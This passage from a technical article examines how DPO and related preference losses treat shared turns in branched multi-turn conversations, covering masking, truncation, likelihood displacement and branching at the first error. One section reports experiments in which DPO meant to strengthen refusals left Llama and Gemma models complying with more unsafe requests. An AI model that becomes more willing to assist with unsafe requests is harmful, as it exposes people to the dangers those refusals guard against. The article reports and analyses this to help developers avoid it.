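| DPO, IPO | summed log-ratios | no | yes |
| R-DPO | summed log-ratios, plus a term for the difference in length | no | yes |
| SLiC-HF, CPO | summed log-probabilities | yes | in the comparison only |
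| SimPO | averaged log-probabilities | no | only if the lengths are equal |
| RRHF | averaged log-probabilities | yes | no |
| ORPO | odds computed from averaged log-probabilities | yes | no |
| KTO | scores each version separately | no | not in general |

R-DPO also corrects for length, but it subtracts one response's length from the other's instead of dividing by length, so the 200 shared tokens cancel in its correction too.

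With ORPO, the cancellation can fail even when both texts are the same length. ORPO turns the average token probability $p$ of each text into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and compares the logarithms of the odds. The derivative of the log odds with respect to $\log p$ is $1/(1-p)$, so the push on a token depends on how probable the rest of its text is. If both texts have 250 tokens, with $p = 0.6$ for the chosen one and 0.5 for the rejected one, the factors are 2.5 and 2, so the shared tokens still get a net upward push.

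KTO trains on single texts labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. It raises the log-ratio of good texts and lowers that of bad ones, and passes each log-ratio through a sigmoid so that the push weakens for texts far from a reference point. If a developer feeds it both hotel conversations, turns 1 and 2 appear once as good text and once as bad. The two pushes are equal at the first step if good and bad examples have equal weight, but they differ later. With the reference point at zero, the push on the good version's tokens is scaled by 0.105 once its $\beta$-scaled log-ratio reaches +2, while the push on the bad version's tokens is scaled by 0.045 at −3, so the shared turns become more likely on balance. If the dataset contains only one of the two versions, there is no opposing push, even at the first step.

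An imitation term can be useful when the shared turns are good and the model is unsure of them, which is why Fodeh and colleagues added their own term for text before the first difference. But it also teaches bad prefixes, and on Anthropic's harmlessness data it would train the model to repeat the harmful replies that crowdworkers chose to continue from. A developer can apply the term only to turns that someone has checked, and mask the rest. For KTO, the program has to find the shared prefix and move it into the prompt before separating the pair, because afterwards there is no second version to compare with.

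### Does autoregressive DPO keep the cancellation?

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) moves the sum in the DPO loss outside the logarithm. Its method, ADPO, splits both replies into pieces, computes a DPO loss for each pair of corresponding pieces, and adds up the losses. Whether shared turns cancel depends on how ADPO splits the replies.

In the "static" version, every piece has the same fixed number of tokens. Shared tokens sit at the same positions in both replies, so they fall into the same pieces and cancel. A piece made entirely of shared text has a margin of zero, so it adds a constant $\log 2$ to the loss but no gradient. With one-token pieces, 200 shared tokens add about 139 to the loss.

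The "adaptive" version, which Oi and colleagues use for their main results, cuts every reply into the same number of pieces, usually 256. A chosen reply of 512 tokens then has two-token pieces, and a rejected reply of 768 has three-token pieces. The 200th token, which both replies share, falls in piece 100 of the chosen reply and piece 67 of the rejected one. Each piece has its own margin $m$ and therefore its own factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$. All the factors are 0.5 at the first step, so the cancellation still holds. It fails once the margins of pieces 100 and 67 differ. If they are 0.4 and 0, with $\beta = 1$, the factors are 0.40 and 0.50, and the shared token loses probability.

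The static version does about as well as the adaptive one in chat, judging by the experiments with Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, where a stronger model compares replies with those of a baseline, DPO won 40.3% of comparisons after a correction for length. ADPO won 45.8% both with one-token static pieces and with the best adaptive setting. On school maths problems, the adaptive version got 68.1% correct and the best static one 66.6%. These experiments used single replies to a prompt, so they don't measure how misaligned pieces affect a long shared prefix. Neither version has that problem if the prefix is part of the prompt.

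### Shared turns that differ after formatting

A chat template can make a shared turn differ between the chosen and rejected versions even when it is identical in the dataset. The template is the code that turns a list of messages into one string with role markers, and it sometimes formats a message differently depending on what comes after it. For example, some templates for reasoning models delete the assistant's reasoning from everything before the latest user message. If turn 2 called a tool and only the rejected version has another user message after it, the template deletes turn 2's reasoning in the rejected version and keeps it in the chosen one.

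The boundary between prompt and reply can also cause trouble, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may merge the last characters of the prompt with the first characters of the reply. Tokenizing the two separately then gives a different sequence from tokenizing them together. Cerebras' *dpo data token generator* tokenizes the joined text, takes everything beyond the length of the tokenized prompt as the reply, and raises an error if the lengths don't match. Splitting between messages is usually safer than splitting inside one, because most chat templates put a special marker between messages that does not merge with the text around it.

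Truncating the history can also break the cancellation, and this is harder to notice. If a program limits sequences to 1,024 tokens and cuts the excess from the beginning, versions of 1,100 and 1,300 tokens lose their first 76 and 276 tokens. Turn 2 then follows different histories in the two versions, so its log-ratios differ and do not cancel. Cutting from the end avoids this but shortens the suffixes, especially in conversations that branch late. A shared prefix of 900 tokens leaves room for only 124 tokens of each suffix, and a prefix of 1,024 tokens leaves none, so the loss for that pair stays at $\log 2$ throughout training.

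A reply can also end up in a context it wasn't written for. In *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, a user takes only the last message of each version as the reply and puts the earlier messages in a single prompt. That works when the versions differ only in the last message. In the hotel example, the rejected apology for losing the room would follow a history in which the customer has just supplied a valid card. The model would soon learn to avoid that absurd reply, but it would learn nothing about charging the expired card, which happened in turn 3. Keeping each version's whole suffix, or comparing only the branch turn, fixes this.

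### User messages after the split

The customer's messages and the payment system's responses differ between the two versions after the split, so they can't cancel. If the training program doesn't mask them, it raises the probability of the customer's messages in the chosen version and lowers the probability of those in the rejected one.

Suppose the rejected version contains 100 tokens of assistant turns and a 300-token error report from the payment system. Three quarters of the downward push then falls on the error report. As the model gets worse at predicting the report, the margin widens and the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 20 from the report alone reduces the factor from 0.05 to 0.012. The assistant's turns then get less than a quarter of the push they would have had, even though the model hasn't learned anything from them.

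*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles this correctly for role-playing chatbots. Two models each continue the same conversation with a simulated user for ten turns, and a judge model picks the better continuation. The loss compares the two continuations given the shared prefix, and it counts only the role-playing character's tokens, not the simulated user's.

### What Hugging Face's library does

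TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for preference training. If a dataset has no separate prompt, TRL's `extract_prompt` function, documented in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, uses all the opening messages that the two versions share as the prompt and removes them from both versions. For the hotel pair, the prompt would correctly be everything before turn 3.

The function compares whole messages in conversational data, so if both versions of turn 3 begin with "Thanks. The card on file", those words stay in the replies, where they cancel under DPO but not under SimPO. The comparison also appears to be strict. EasyDeL, a training library that contains a copy of older TRL code, checks the messages one by one and stops at the first that isn't equal, so a stray space in one version of turn 1 would leave every later message in the replies. EasyDeL also checks separately for datasets that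 already include a prompt, so if a developer has put only the opening message in the prompt, the library may not move the remaining shared turns there.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* recommends giving the prompt explicitly. The default is the standard summed DPO loss, but the trainer also offers a SimPO-style loss that divides by the number of unmasked tokens, a supervised loss on the chosen text, and several losses that score each text against its label. Its example of a combined loss weights the DPO loss at 0.8 and the supervised loss at 1.0. By default, the trainer cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by removing the excess from the end. Setting `max_length` to `None` disables this, and the option to cut from the beginning is being phased out.

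The documentation lists no option for masking user messages inside the chosen and rejected texts. It allows tool responses in those texts and doesn't mention whether the loss skips them. Until a check shows otherwise, a developer with multi-turn suffixes should assume that user and tool tokens count toward the loss. The trainer accepts a custom data collator, the function that assembles training batches, which could mask everything except the assistant's tokens. Pairs that end with the branch turn avoid the problem because no user message follows.

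### An equality test

A developer can check the derivation on a few dozen pairs before training. The developer prepares each pair twice, once with the shared turns in the prompt and once with them at the start of both replies. The loss and gradient are then computed for both versions, with the same weights and with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) disabled. Under ordinary DPO, the results should agree to within rounding error. That error is small with 32-bit numbers, but TRL trains with 16-bit numbers by default.

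Automatic prompt extraction has to be off for the second format, or the program will silently convert it into the first. Before training, the DPO loss is $\log 2$ in both formats even if the code is wrong, so the loss can reveal an error only after some training steps. The gradient shows unequal weights from the first step. For the hotel pair, ordinary DPO gives the same margin in both formats, but averaging the earlier log-ratios over length gives a margin of 0.0041 with the shared turns in the replies and 0.018 with them in the prompt. For static ADPO, the losses differ by $\log 2$ for each fully shared piece even when the code is correct, so only the gradients are comparable.

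If the results disagree, printing the log-ratio of each shared token in both versions usually shows where the fault is. If the values differ from some token onwards, the cause is probably a template, a tokenizer or a shortened history. If they agree everywhere, the cause is probably an average, a turn weight or an imitation term in the loss.

Unmasked user messages pass this test because they come after the split and are part of the replies in both formats. You can find them by converting the tokens that the loss counts back into text and reading it. For the hotel pair, that text should contain turns 3 and 4 of each version and nothing that the customer or the payment system wrote. If the text is empty, the length limit has removed the suffix.

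## After the branch, which turns does the signal reach?

The loss can directly train any assistant turn from the branch turn onwards, but only if the developer includes that turn in the trained span. The span can be the branch turn alone, a run of a few turns, or the whole suffix. In the most direct experiment on the subject, which used social dialogues, the trained span mattered more than where the conversations split.

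### What each span would teach the hotel assistant

Suppose both hotel conversations continue to turn 5. In the chosen version, the assistant asks for a new card in turn 3, confirms the booking in turn 4 and gives the wrong checkout time in turn 5. In the rejected version, it charges the expired card, apologizes for losing the room and then offers a place on the waiting list.

If the loss covers turn 3 alone, training makes the request for a new card more likely and the attempt to charge the old one less likely. Turns 4 and 5 get no direct signal. This targets the turn where the booking went wrong, but it doesn't directly train the assistant to use the new card number correctly, and asking for a card helps only if it does. Ma and colleagues checked whether later turns improve without direct training. When they trained on only the first turn of each segment, the probability gap between the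 winning and losing segments grew about as fast as the gap at that first turn, so the later turns had hardly changed.

Some faults appear only over several turns. Zhang and colleagues describe a role-playing agent that ends every reply with a question. Each reply looks attentive, but the whole conversation feels mechanical, and comparing two single replies doesn't reveal the pattern. *MUSIC* raises the same objection to datasets whose pairs differ only in the final turn.

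There is still a good argument for training single turns. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that optimizing one reply at a time can be a policy improvement step for the whole conversation, which means it raises the model's expected final result. This requires scoring each reply by how the conversation turns out when the current model continues it. Rollouts provide such a score, but a judge who reads only turn 3 does not. REFUEL, a reinforcement-learning method for dialogue, compares two rollouts from the same point and trains only the branch turn.

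If the loss covers the whole suffix, training also makes the wrong checkout time more likely because it appears in the winning conversation. It makes the waiting-list offer less likely, even though that was a sound reply, because it appears in the losing one. Ending the loss after turn 4 avoids both errors, but it still discourages the apology, which was the right thing to say to a customer who had just lost a room.

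### Three turns, five turns or all of them

Ma and colleagues tested these options with SDPO, their method for social dialogues. With $\delta_t$ for the log-ratio of turn $t$, as before, the loss for a segment of $n$ turns starting at the branch turn $b$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=b}^{b+n-1}\big(\delta_t^w-\delta_t^l\big)\Big)$$

With $n=1$, this is DPO on the branch turn. If $n$ covers every turn from the branch onward and both versions have the same number of turns, it is DPO on the whole suffix.

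The experiments used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other, for instance to negotiate a price. GPT-4o rates how far the agent reached its goal, from 0 to 10, and the effect on the relationship, from −5 to 5. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo, then collected conversations in which the trained model scored below 7. GPT-4o picked a faulty turn in each, and the model produced five rollouts from just before that turn. If the best rollout beat the original, it became the chosen version and the original became the rejected one, which gave 1,019 pairs. GPT-4o then marked the part of the chosen version that explained its higher score, and the program took a segment of the same length from the rejected version.

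For comparison, they trained with ETO, a method from *Trial and Error* (2024) that applies the DPO loss to pairs of whole attempts at a task, one failed and one successful. Here, ETO used the same losing conversations as SDPO but paired them with new ones sampled from the beginning of the conversation.

| Trained span | Goal (self-chat) | Relationship (self-chat) | Goal (with GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
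| None (imitation only) | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 |
| Branch turn alone | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 |
| Segment of length 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 | 8.10 |
| Segment of length 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 | 8.09 |
| Segment selected by GPT-4o (SDPO) | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 |
| All turns from the error onwards | 8.19 | 3.34 | 7.97 |
| Whole sessions from scratch (ETO) | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 |

In self-chat, the trained model plays both characters. The segment lengths probably count both characters' messages, because every segment begins and ends with the agent speaking and the selected lengths are all odd. A length of 3 would then mean two agent turns, and a length of 5 would mean three.

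The selected segments and the full suffixes come from the same branched conversations, so those two rows differ only in which turns were trained on. Cutting the tail raised the goal score from 8.19 to 8.56. Whole sessions sampled from scratch scored 8.29, so branching at the error beat them only when the tail was cut. ETO had better examples to learn from, though, because conversations sampled from the start reached higher scores than those sampled from the middle.

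The small differences in the table are weak evidence because each score comes from a single test run. GPT-4o chose a length of 3 for 909 of the 1,019 pairs, so the selected segments differ from the fixed ones in only 110 pairs. Ma and colleagues credit the selection for the gain from 8.40 to 8.56, but with GPT-4o as the other character, the gain is only 0.03. If noise can produce a gap of 0.16, the gap of 0.10 between the last two rows could also be noise.

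The advantage of several turns over one is larger and also appears when GPT-4o plays the other character. Mistral, a model from another company, scored in the same order, with 8.13 for the branch turn alone, 8.30 for whole sessions and 8.48 for SDPO. On SOTOPIA's hardest tasks, Llama's self-chat goal score was 6.51 after imitation, 6.40 with whole sessions, 6.69 with the branch turn alone and 7.10 with SDPO. But GPT-4o located the errors, selected the segments, played the other character in some conversations and graded all of them, so some of SDPO's lead may reflect GPT-4o's biases.

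### When the losing side is longer

Ma and colleagues also tried segments of unequal length. With a rejected segment of length 1 and a chosen one of length 3, the goal score was 7.77, slightly below the starting model's. With lengths of 3 and 5, it was 8.07. When they swapped the lengths, making the rejected segment longer, training collapsed and the models could no longer hold a conversation.

They attribute these results to the normalizing constant $Z$, which cancels in their derivation only if both segments have the same number of turns. This fits their finding that a smaller mismatch did less damage, but doesn't explain why only one direction collapsed. In their derivation, $Z$ is the same for every turn, so an unmatched turn adds a fixed number to the margin. That number changes the size of a pair's update, but not which tokens become more or less likely.

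A simpler explanation is that log-probabilities can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 in log-probability but can lose any amount. If the chosen segment is longer, the unmatched turns get an upward push that weakens as they become likely, much as in ordinary imitation. If the rejected segment is longer, the model can keep widening the margin by making the unmatched turns ever less likely, even though they consist mostly of ordinary words that it needs elsewhere. Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

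Rejected conversations are often longer because dissatisfied customers keep writing. In the hotel example, a complaint would add turns to the rejected version and put the pair in the dangerous group. Cutting both suffixes to the same number of turns prevents this, although a turn in one version may still contain many more tokens than the matching turn in the other.

### Do sound turns in a losing conversation matter?

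Ma and colleagues acknowledge that even their shortened rejected segments may contain turns without errors. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, describe the same problem with DPO on whole attempts by tool-using agents. Most turns of a failed attempt can be correct, but the loss still lowers their probability. They weight each turn instead of shortening the attempt. Turns to which the reference model assigns low probability get a higher weight, because they assume these turns need the most training. In one failed attempt they examined, the model was least confident at turns 10 and 11, the turns where it went wrong.

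They compared weighted and ordinary DPO on two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments), using Qwen2.5-7B. On familiar kinds of ScienceWorld tasks, ordinary DPO on whole attempts scored 69.1, below the 71.8 of plain imitation, and weighting the turns raised the score to 72.3. On the other three test sets, the weights changed the score by less than a point, which is about the spread between repeated runs. Because the pairs are whole attempts rather than branched conversations, the results show only that equal weights can lower scores, though they don't always.

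Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, give a theoretical reason why the harm may be limited. They study reinforcement learning with methods such as GRPO, which score a whole rollout and apply that score to each of its turns. They call a state routine if the chances of success are the same whichever reply the model picks. Replies in such states contribute nothing to the update on average. Suppose the room is already lost and the assistant can apologize in several ways. Each time one apology appears in a losing rollout, the update makes that wording less likely and the others more likely. Because the model samples each wording in proportion to its probability, these changes cancel out over many rollouts.

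The remaining noise grows with the number of routine turns. If a share $\rho$ of the turns affects the outcome, judging each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, as long as the estimates for single turns are accurate. This advantage is five times as large when one turn in a hundred is decisive as when one in four is. In a small artificial environment where Pernot and Retault could set $\rho$ exactly, the formula explained 99.9% of the variation.

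DPO satisfies the conditions for this cancellation only at the first training step, and only if the model being trained wrote both suffixes. After that, the model has changed but the dataset hasn't, so each pass through the data pushes the same apologies down again. If an expert or a stronger model wrote the chosen version, the upward pushes don't cancel even at the first step, and the model also picks up the expert's habits on routine turns. That may be welcome, but the preference label wasn't given for those habits.

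### Dialogue games and role-play

Horst and colleagues trained models on preference pairs from dialogue games, with each pair covering either one turn or a whole game. On new rounds of the games used in training, both kinds of pair left the models worse than they were after imitation training. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 53.6 after imitation, 38.7 after the single-turn pairs and 36.9 after the whole-game pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.1, 33.3 and 32.3, in the same order.

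After imitation, the larger model completed 82% of its games within the rules. This fell to 68% after training on the single-turn pairs and 52% after the whole-game pairs. The quality of play in completed games was 65.7 after imitation, 57.2 after single turns and 70.4 after whole games. Training on whole games thus seems to have taught the model strategy while making it worse at following the rules. However, a model that completes fewer games may be completing the easier ones, which would raise its quality score even if its play had not improved.

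The single-turn pairs also rest on the assumption that every turn of a won game was good. But players who win a round of Taboo have often made wrong guesses first, and a pair built on a wrong guess teaches the model to make that guess. Horst and colleagues point out that the assumption is weakest when players correct or clarify something during the game.

The role-playing study by Zhang and colleagues favors longer spans. Their 6,000 pairs each compare two ten-turn continuations of one conversation, written by two models from a pool of five commercial ones. The continuation that an automatic judge preferred became the history for the next round, until the conversation reached 50 turns. Human raters scored the resulting 32-billion-parameter model on a scale from 1 to 5:

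| Training | Average | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the selected conversations | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Then DPO on single turns | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| Then DPO on ten-turn segments | 3.37 | 3.56 |

Single-turn DPO made the model worse, mainly at staying in character, which shows over many turns. But the single-turn pairs came from a judge that scored single turns, so the experiment changed both the label and the trained span at once. The improvement of 0.05 from segment pairs is small on a five-point scale. The model being trained also wrote neither side of the pairs, which makes the result hard to compare with SDPO's, where the trained model's own rollouts supplied the chosen versions.

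### How the chosen reply can lose probability

The trained span determines which replies the loss acts on directly, but training towards a reply doesn't guarantee that it becomes more likely. The loss falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected replies widens, which also happens when both lose probability and the rejected one loses more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen replies falls along with the loss. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may be better or worse.

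Yuan and colleagues explain when this happens. As before, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected suffixes. One small step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ appears in both, so neither reply can move independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

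If the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 for the chosen reply and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen reply changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected reply by $-4C$. The margin grows by $3C$, but both replies become less likely. If the squared lengths are swapped, the changes are $+4C$ and $+C$, so the rejected reply also becomes more likely. The chosen reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. Yuan and colleagues often found a longer gradient on the rejected side, so that both replies lost probability. A rejected suffix with more tokens tends to have a longer gradient, because each token adds a term.

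### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

In the simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues, a model reads a statement and answers with a single word. They trained it with DPO on one prompt, with one preferred and one rejected word. In every run, the probability of the preferred word dropped by at least 0.21 at some point. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

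A small calculation shows how this can happen. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, negation and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of their difference, (−0.2, −1). Adding that difference once lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and the score of "No" by 0.2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens by 1.04, which lowers the loss, but the odds of "Yes" against "No" are now about 1.5 times what they were. "No" and "Never" have such similar negation coordinates that their difference is almost entirely in emphasis.

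Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred word gains probability in a one-word setting like this. Their proof assumes that training changes only the word vectors, not the text's vector. In the runs by Razin and colleagues, training could change both.

Razin and colleagues also tested this on safety training, with pairs that resemble branched ones because a single model wrote both replies to the same text. They sampled two replies to each unsafe request, had a judge model label each reply as a refusal or not, and marked refusals as the preferred replies. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals and a reward model broke the tie. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

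In hotel conversations, training on a pair of acceptable turns can therefore be harmful. If both versions of turn 3 ask for a new card and a judge prefers the friendlier wording, training may lower the probability of both requests and raise the probability of charging the old card. Tool calls add to the risk because often very few are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and attributes the harm from displacement in those areas to the small number of correct answers.

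### Finding the pairs that cause it

Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues noticed in 2024 that chosen replies lost probability when the two replies in a pair differed by only a few edits. This would make branch turns with similar wording the main suspects. Razin and colleagues tested it by sorting a dataset by edit distance and training on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The distance did not predict which groups lost probability. They propose a different measure, the CHES score:

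$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all tokens of the chosen reply, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected reply. The expression has the same form as the condition for the chosen reply's probability to fall, with internal vectors in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. Chosen replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores.

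In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues normalized the scores for reply length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Pairs of two refusals mostly had high scores, even though two refusals can use different words. When the filter kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again. To avoid that drop, a developer has to discard at least 85% of the pairs after generating two rollouts for each.

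Without the length correction, high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected reply. The internal vectors of different replies usually point in similar directions, so each additional rejected token raises the score. This fits the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw with longer rejected segments, although they didn't measure the score.

Pal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the loss whenever the chosen text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a plain imitation term on the chosen text and finds that this largely prevents the drop in likelihood. In the safety experiment, an imitation term stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further. In a branched pair, both the penalty and the imitation term would also act on the shared turns unless those turns are in the prompt. *Small-Margin Preferences Still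 Matter* (2026) moves difficult pairs from DPO to the supervised step instead of discarding them. For two acceptable versions of turn 3, this would teach the model to ask for a card without teaching it to avoid asking in other words.

The problem is visible early. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen replies through four passes over the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. A developer can therefore check for the problem after one pass by printing the log-ratio of each chosen turn in the span. In the hotel pair, a log-ratio of +2 for turn 4 and −3 for turn 3 would mean that the assistant has become more likely to confirm bookings and less likely to ask for the card it needs to make them.

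## What happens when you branch at the first error?

To branch at the first error, a developer collects conversations that ended badly and has a person or a model find the first faulty turn in each. The model in training then produces several rollouts from just before that turn. If one ends better than the original, it becomes the chosen version and the original becomes the rejected one. For the hotel pair, a reviewer could have traced the customer's failure to get a room to the expired card in turn 3, and a new rollout could have asked for another card.

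Branching at the first error suits DPO, which directly trains only the turns from the branch onward. Skipping the earlier turns does little harm if they were sound. If the two versions split at turn 1 instead, the loss would also push down the losing conversation's sensible question about the number of guests. Branching later also gives the customer fewer chances to change the outcome, so a better ending is more likely to be due to the assistant. This reasoning holds only if somebody can find the faulty turn and the turns before it don't need to improve.

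### Step-DPO and what followed it

The best-known version of the rule covers written solutions to maths problems, not conversations. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue that most wrong solutions begin correctly and go wrong midway, so DPO on whole solutions also penalizes the correct opening steps. They had a model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person checked each solution up to the first mistake, which became the rejected step. The model then wrote several new continuations from the last correct step, and the first step of one that reached the right answer became the chosen step. In one example, the model needs the positive equivalent of −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, while the chosen step divides by 12 and correctly gets 3.

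Each pair ends at the branch step, so the trained span is a single step. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 test problems that two models solved, before and after training:

| Model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, about 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

With equal amounts of data, models trained with Step-DPO solved 40 more problems than those trained with DPO at the smaller size, a difference that could be due to chance, and 80 more at the larger size.

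The source of the correction also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the chosen steps, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives such text a very low probability, which is hard to raise through training. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect in social dialogue. Rollouts by GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 for training on the model's own. The method therefore depends substantially on resampling from the model itself.

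Later work criticised Step-DPO for learning only from the step at the first error. *CPL* (2024) grants that first-error pairs may have more accurate labels but argues that they explore too little of the space of possible solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method ignores every other step and needs GPT-4 or people to find the error. Full-Step-DPO trains a second model to score each step, then weights the steps by their scores. A step with score $r$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma r}$ in the chosen solution and $e^{-\gamma r}$ in the rejected one, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant and each solution's weights add up to one. The paper reports that this consistently beat both DPO and Step-DPO on maths problems.

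On a branched pair, these weights would stop the shared turns from cancelling, which may be useful. Suppose turn 1 of the hotel conversation scores 0.9 and turn 2, the premature promise of a room, scores 0.5. The chosen turns 3 and 4 score 0.9 each and the rejected ones 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, turn 1 gets a net weight of +0.13 and turn 2 gets −0.03, so training would make the good opening more likely and the premature promise slightly less likely. This depends on the scores being accurate, and Xu and colleagues tested the weights on separate solutions to maths problems, not on branched conversations.

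*Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search for the error by creating rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a specified step. However, these deliberate mistakes may not resemble the ones the model makes by itself.

### What counts as an error in a conversation?

A maths step is usually right or wrong, but Ma and colleagues call errors in social dialogue "a relatively ambiguous concept". Their method, SDPO, uses GPT-4o to pick one of the agent's messages that is relatively critical to the agent's goal, leaves room for a better result, and could have made the relationship warmer without hurting the goal. The prompt doesn't specify the earliest such message. If an agent opens a negotiation with a poor offer and insults the other party two turns later, GPT-4o may well choose the insult. SDPO may therefore branch after the first error, or at a turn that isn't an error at all.

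Three authors independently checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 random pairs. On average, they judged 27.3 correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 incorrect. The ambiguous choices were reasonable, but the authors couldn't tell whether they were the best. The check probably overstates GPT-4o's accuracy, because the 40 pairs came from the finished dataset. That dataset excludes conversations in which none of the five rollouts beat the original, and excluding them probably removed some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

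The positions of the chosen turns are as follows:

| Message index | Agent's turn | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 358 | 30% |
| 3 | second | 580 | 48% |
| 5 | third | 104 | 9% |
| 7 or later | fourth or later | 160 | 13% |

The indices are odd numbers because the count seems to start at 0 with the background information and to include the other party's messages, so index 3 is the agent's second turn. The numbers add up to 1,202, although the dataset has 1,019 pairs, perhaps because they include conversations that produced no better rollout. More than three quarters of the branches start at the agent's first or second turn, so SDPO does train early turns. Early branches may be more common in negotiations, since the opening offer shapes what follows.

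### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

If a model sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails, a developer can look for the point where a successful run and a failed run diverge. Tang (2026) does this on tau2-bench, a test in which an agent uses a company's tools to help a simulated customer, in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, and every chosen action comes from its own successful runs.

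The program first takes the decision point in the failed run and searches the successful runs of the same task for a matching moment. Two moments match if they concern the same record, such as a reservation, the agent has the same kind of goal pending, and at least 40% of the facts known in either run are known in both. If the agent then acts differently in the two runs, the successful run's history becomes the prompt, its next action becomes the chosen reply, and the failed run's action becomes the rejected one. If no moment matches, the program compares the two runs message by message from the start, treating messages as identical if they have the same sender and the same first 50 characters.

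Two runs can differ without either being wrong, so Tang filters the candidate pairs using the benchmark's records of which tool calls were correct. The filter drops a pair if the successful run had already made a wrong call before the split, or if the rejected action was correct. It removed 57% of the candidates in the retail tasks, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. Labeling pairs by outcome alone would have kept all of these.

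That left 161 pairs. Tang had already raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338 with ToolGraph, a guide to which tools usually follow each other in successful runs. DPO on the 161 pairs raised it to 0.355. Most of the gain came from airline tasks (0.667 to 0.713) and retail tasks (0.289 to 0.319). In retail, 28 tasks improved and 18 got worse. The 0.017 gain is about six more successes over 375 tasks. The pairs came from the same tasks as the test, and Tang chose the best of 16 training settings by the test score, so this is weak evidence that the method helps.

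The state matching takes the rejected action from the failed run but places it after the successful run's history. Suppose the customer has given an arrival time in the successful hotel run but not in the failed one. Asking for it was right in the failed run but makes no sense after the successful run's history. The pair would teach the assistant to avoid a question it would hardly ever ask there, and drift could make it ask less often where it should. The correctness filter may not catch this, because Tang's pseudocode applies it only to pairs from the message-by-message comparison. Resampling avoids the problem because the developer samples both actions from the same prefix, so each fits its context.

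Context mattered in another way. In an earlier attempt, Tang trained on pairs without the ToolGraph instructions that the deployed model received, and the reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

Results on the telecom tasks hardly changed. In about half of the runs, the agent used up all 50 allowed steps looking up one phone line after another before changing anything. Each lookup may be defensible, and the mistake is that the agent never stops, so there is no obvious first error to branch from. Tang notes that DPO on diverging actions gives no direct signal for runs that never reach an action.

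### How often do models find the right turn?

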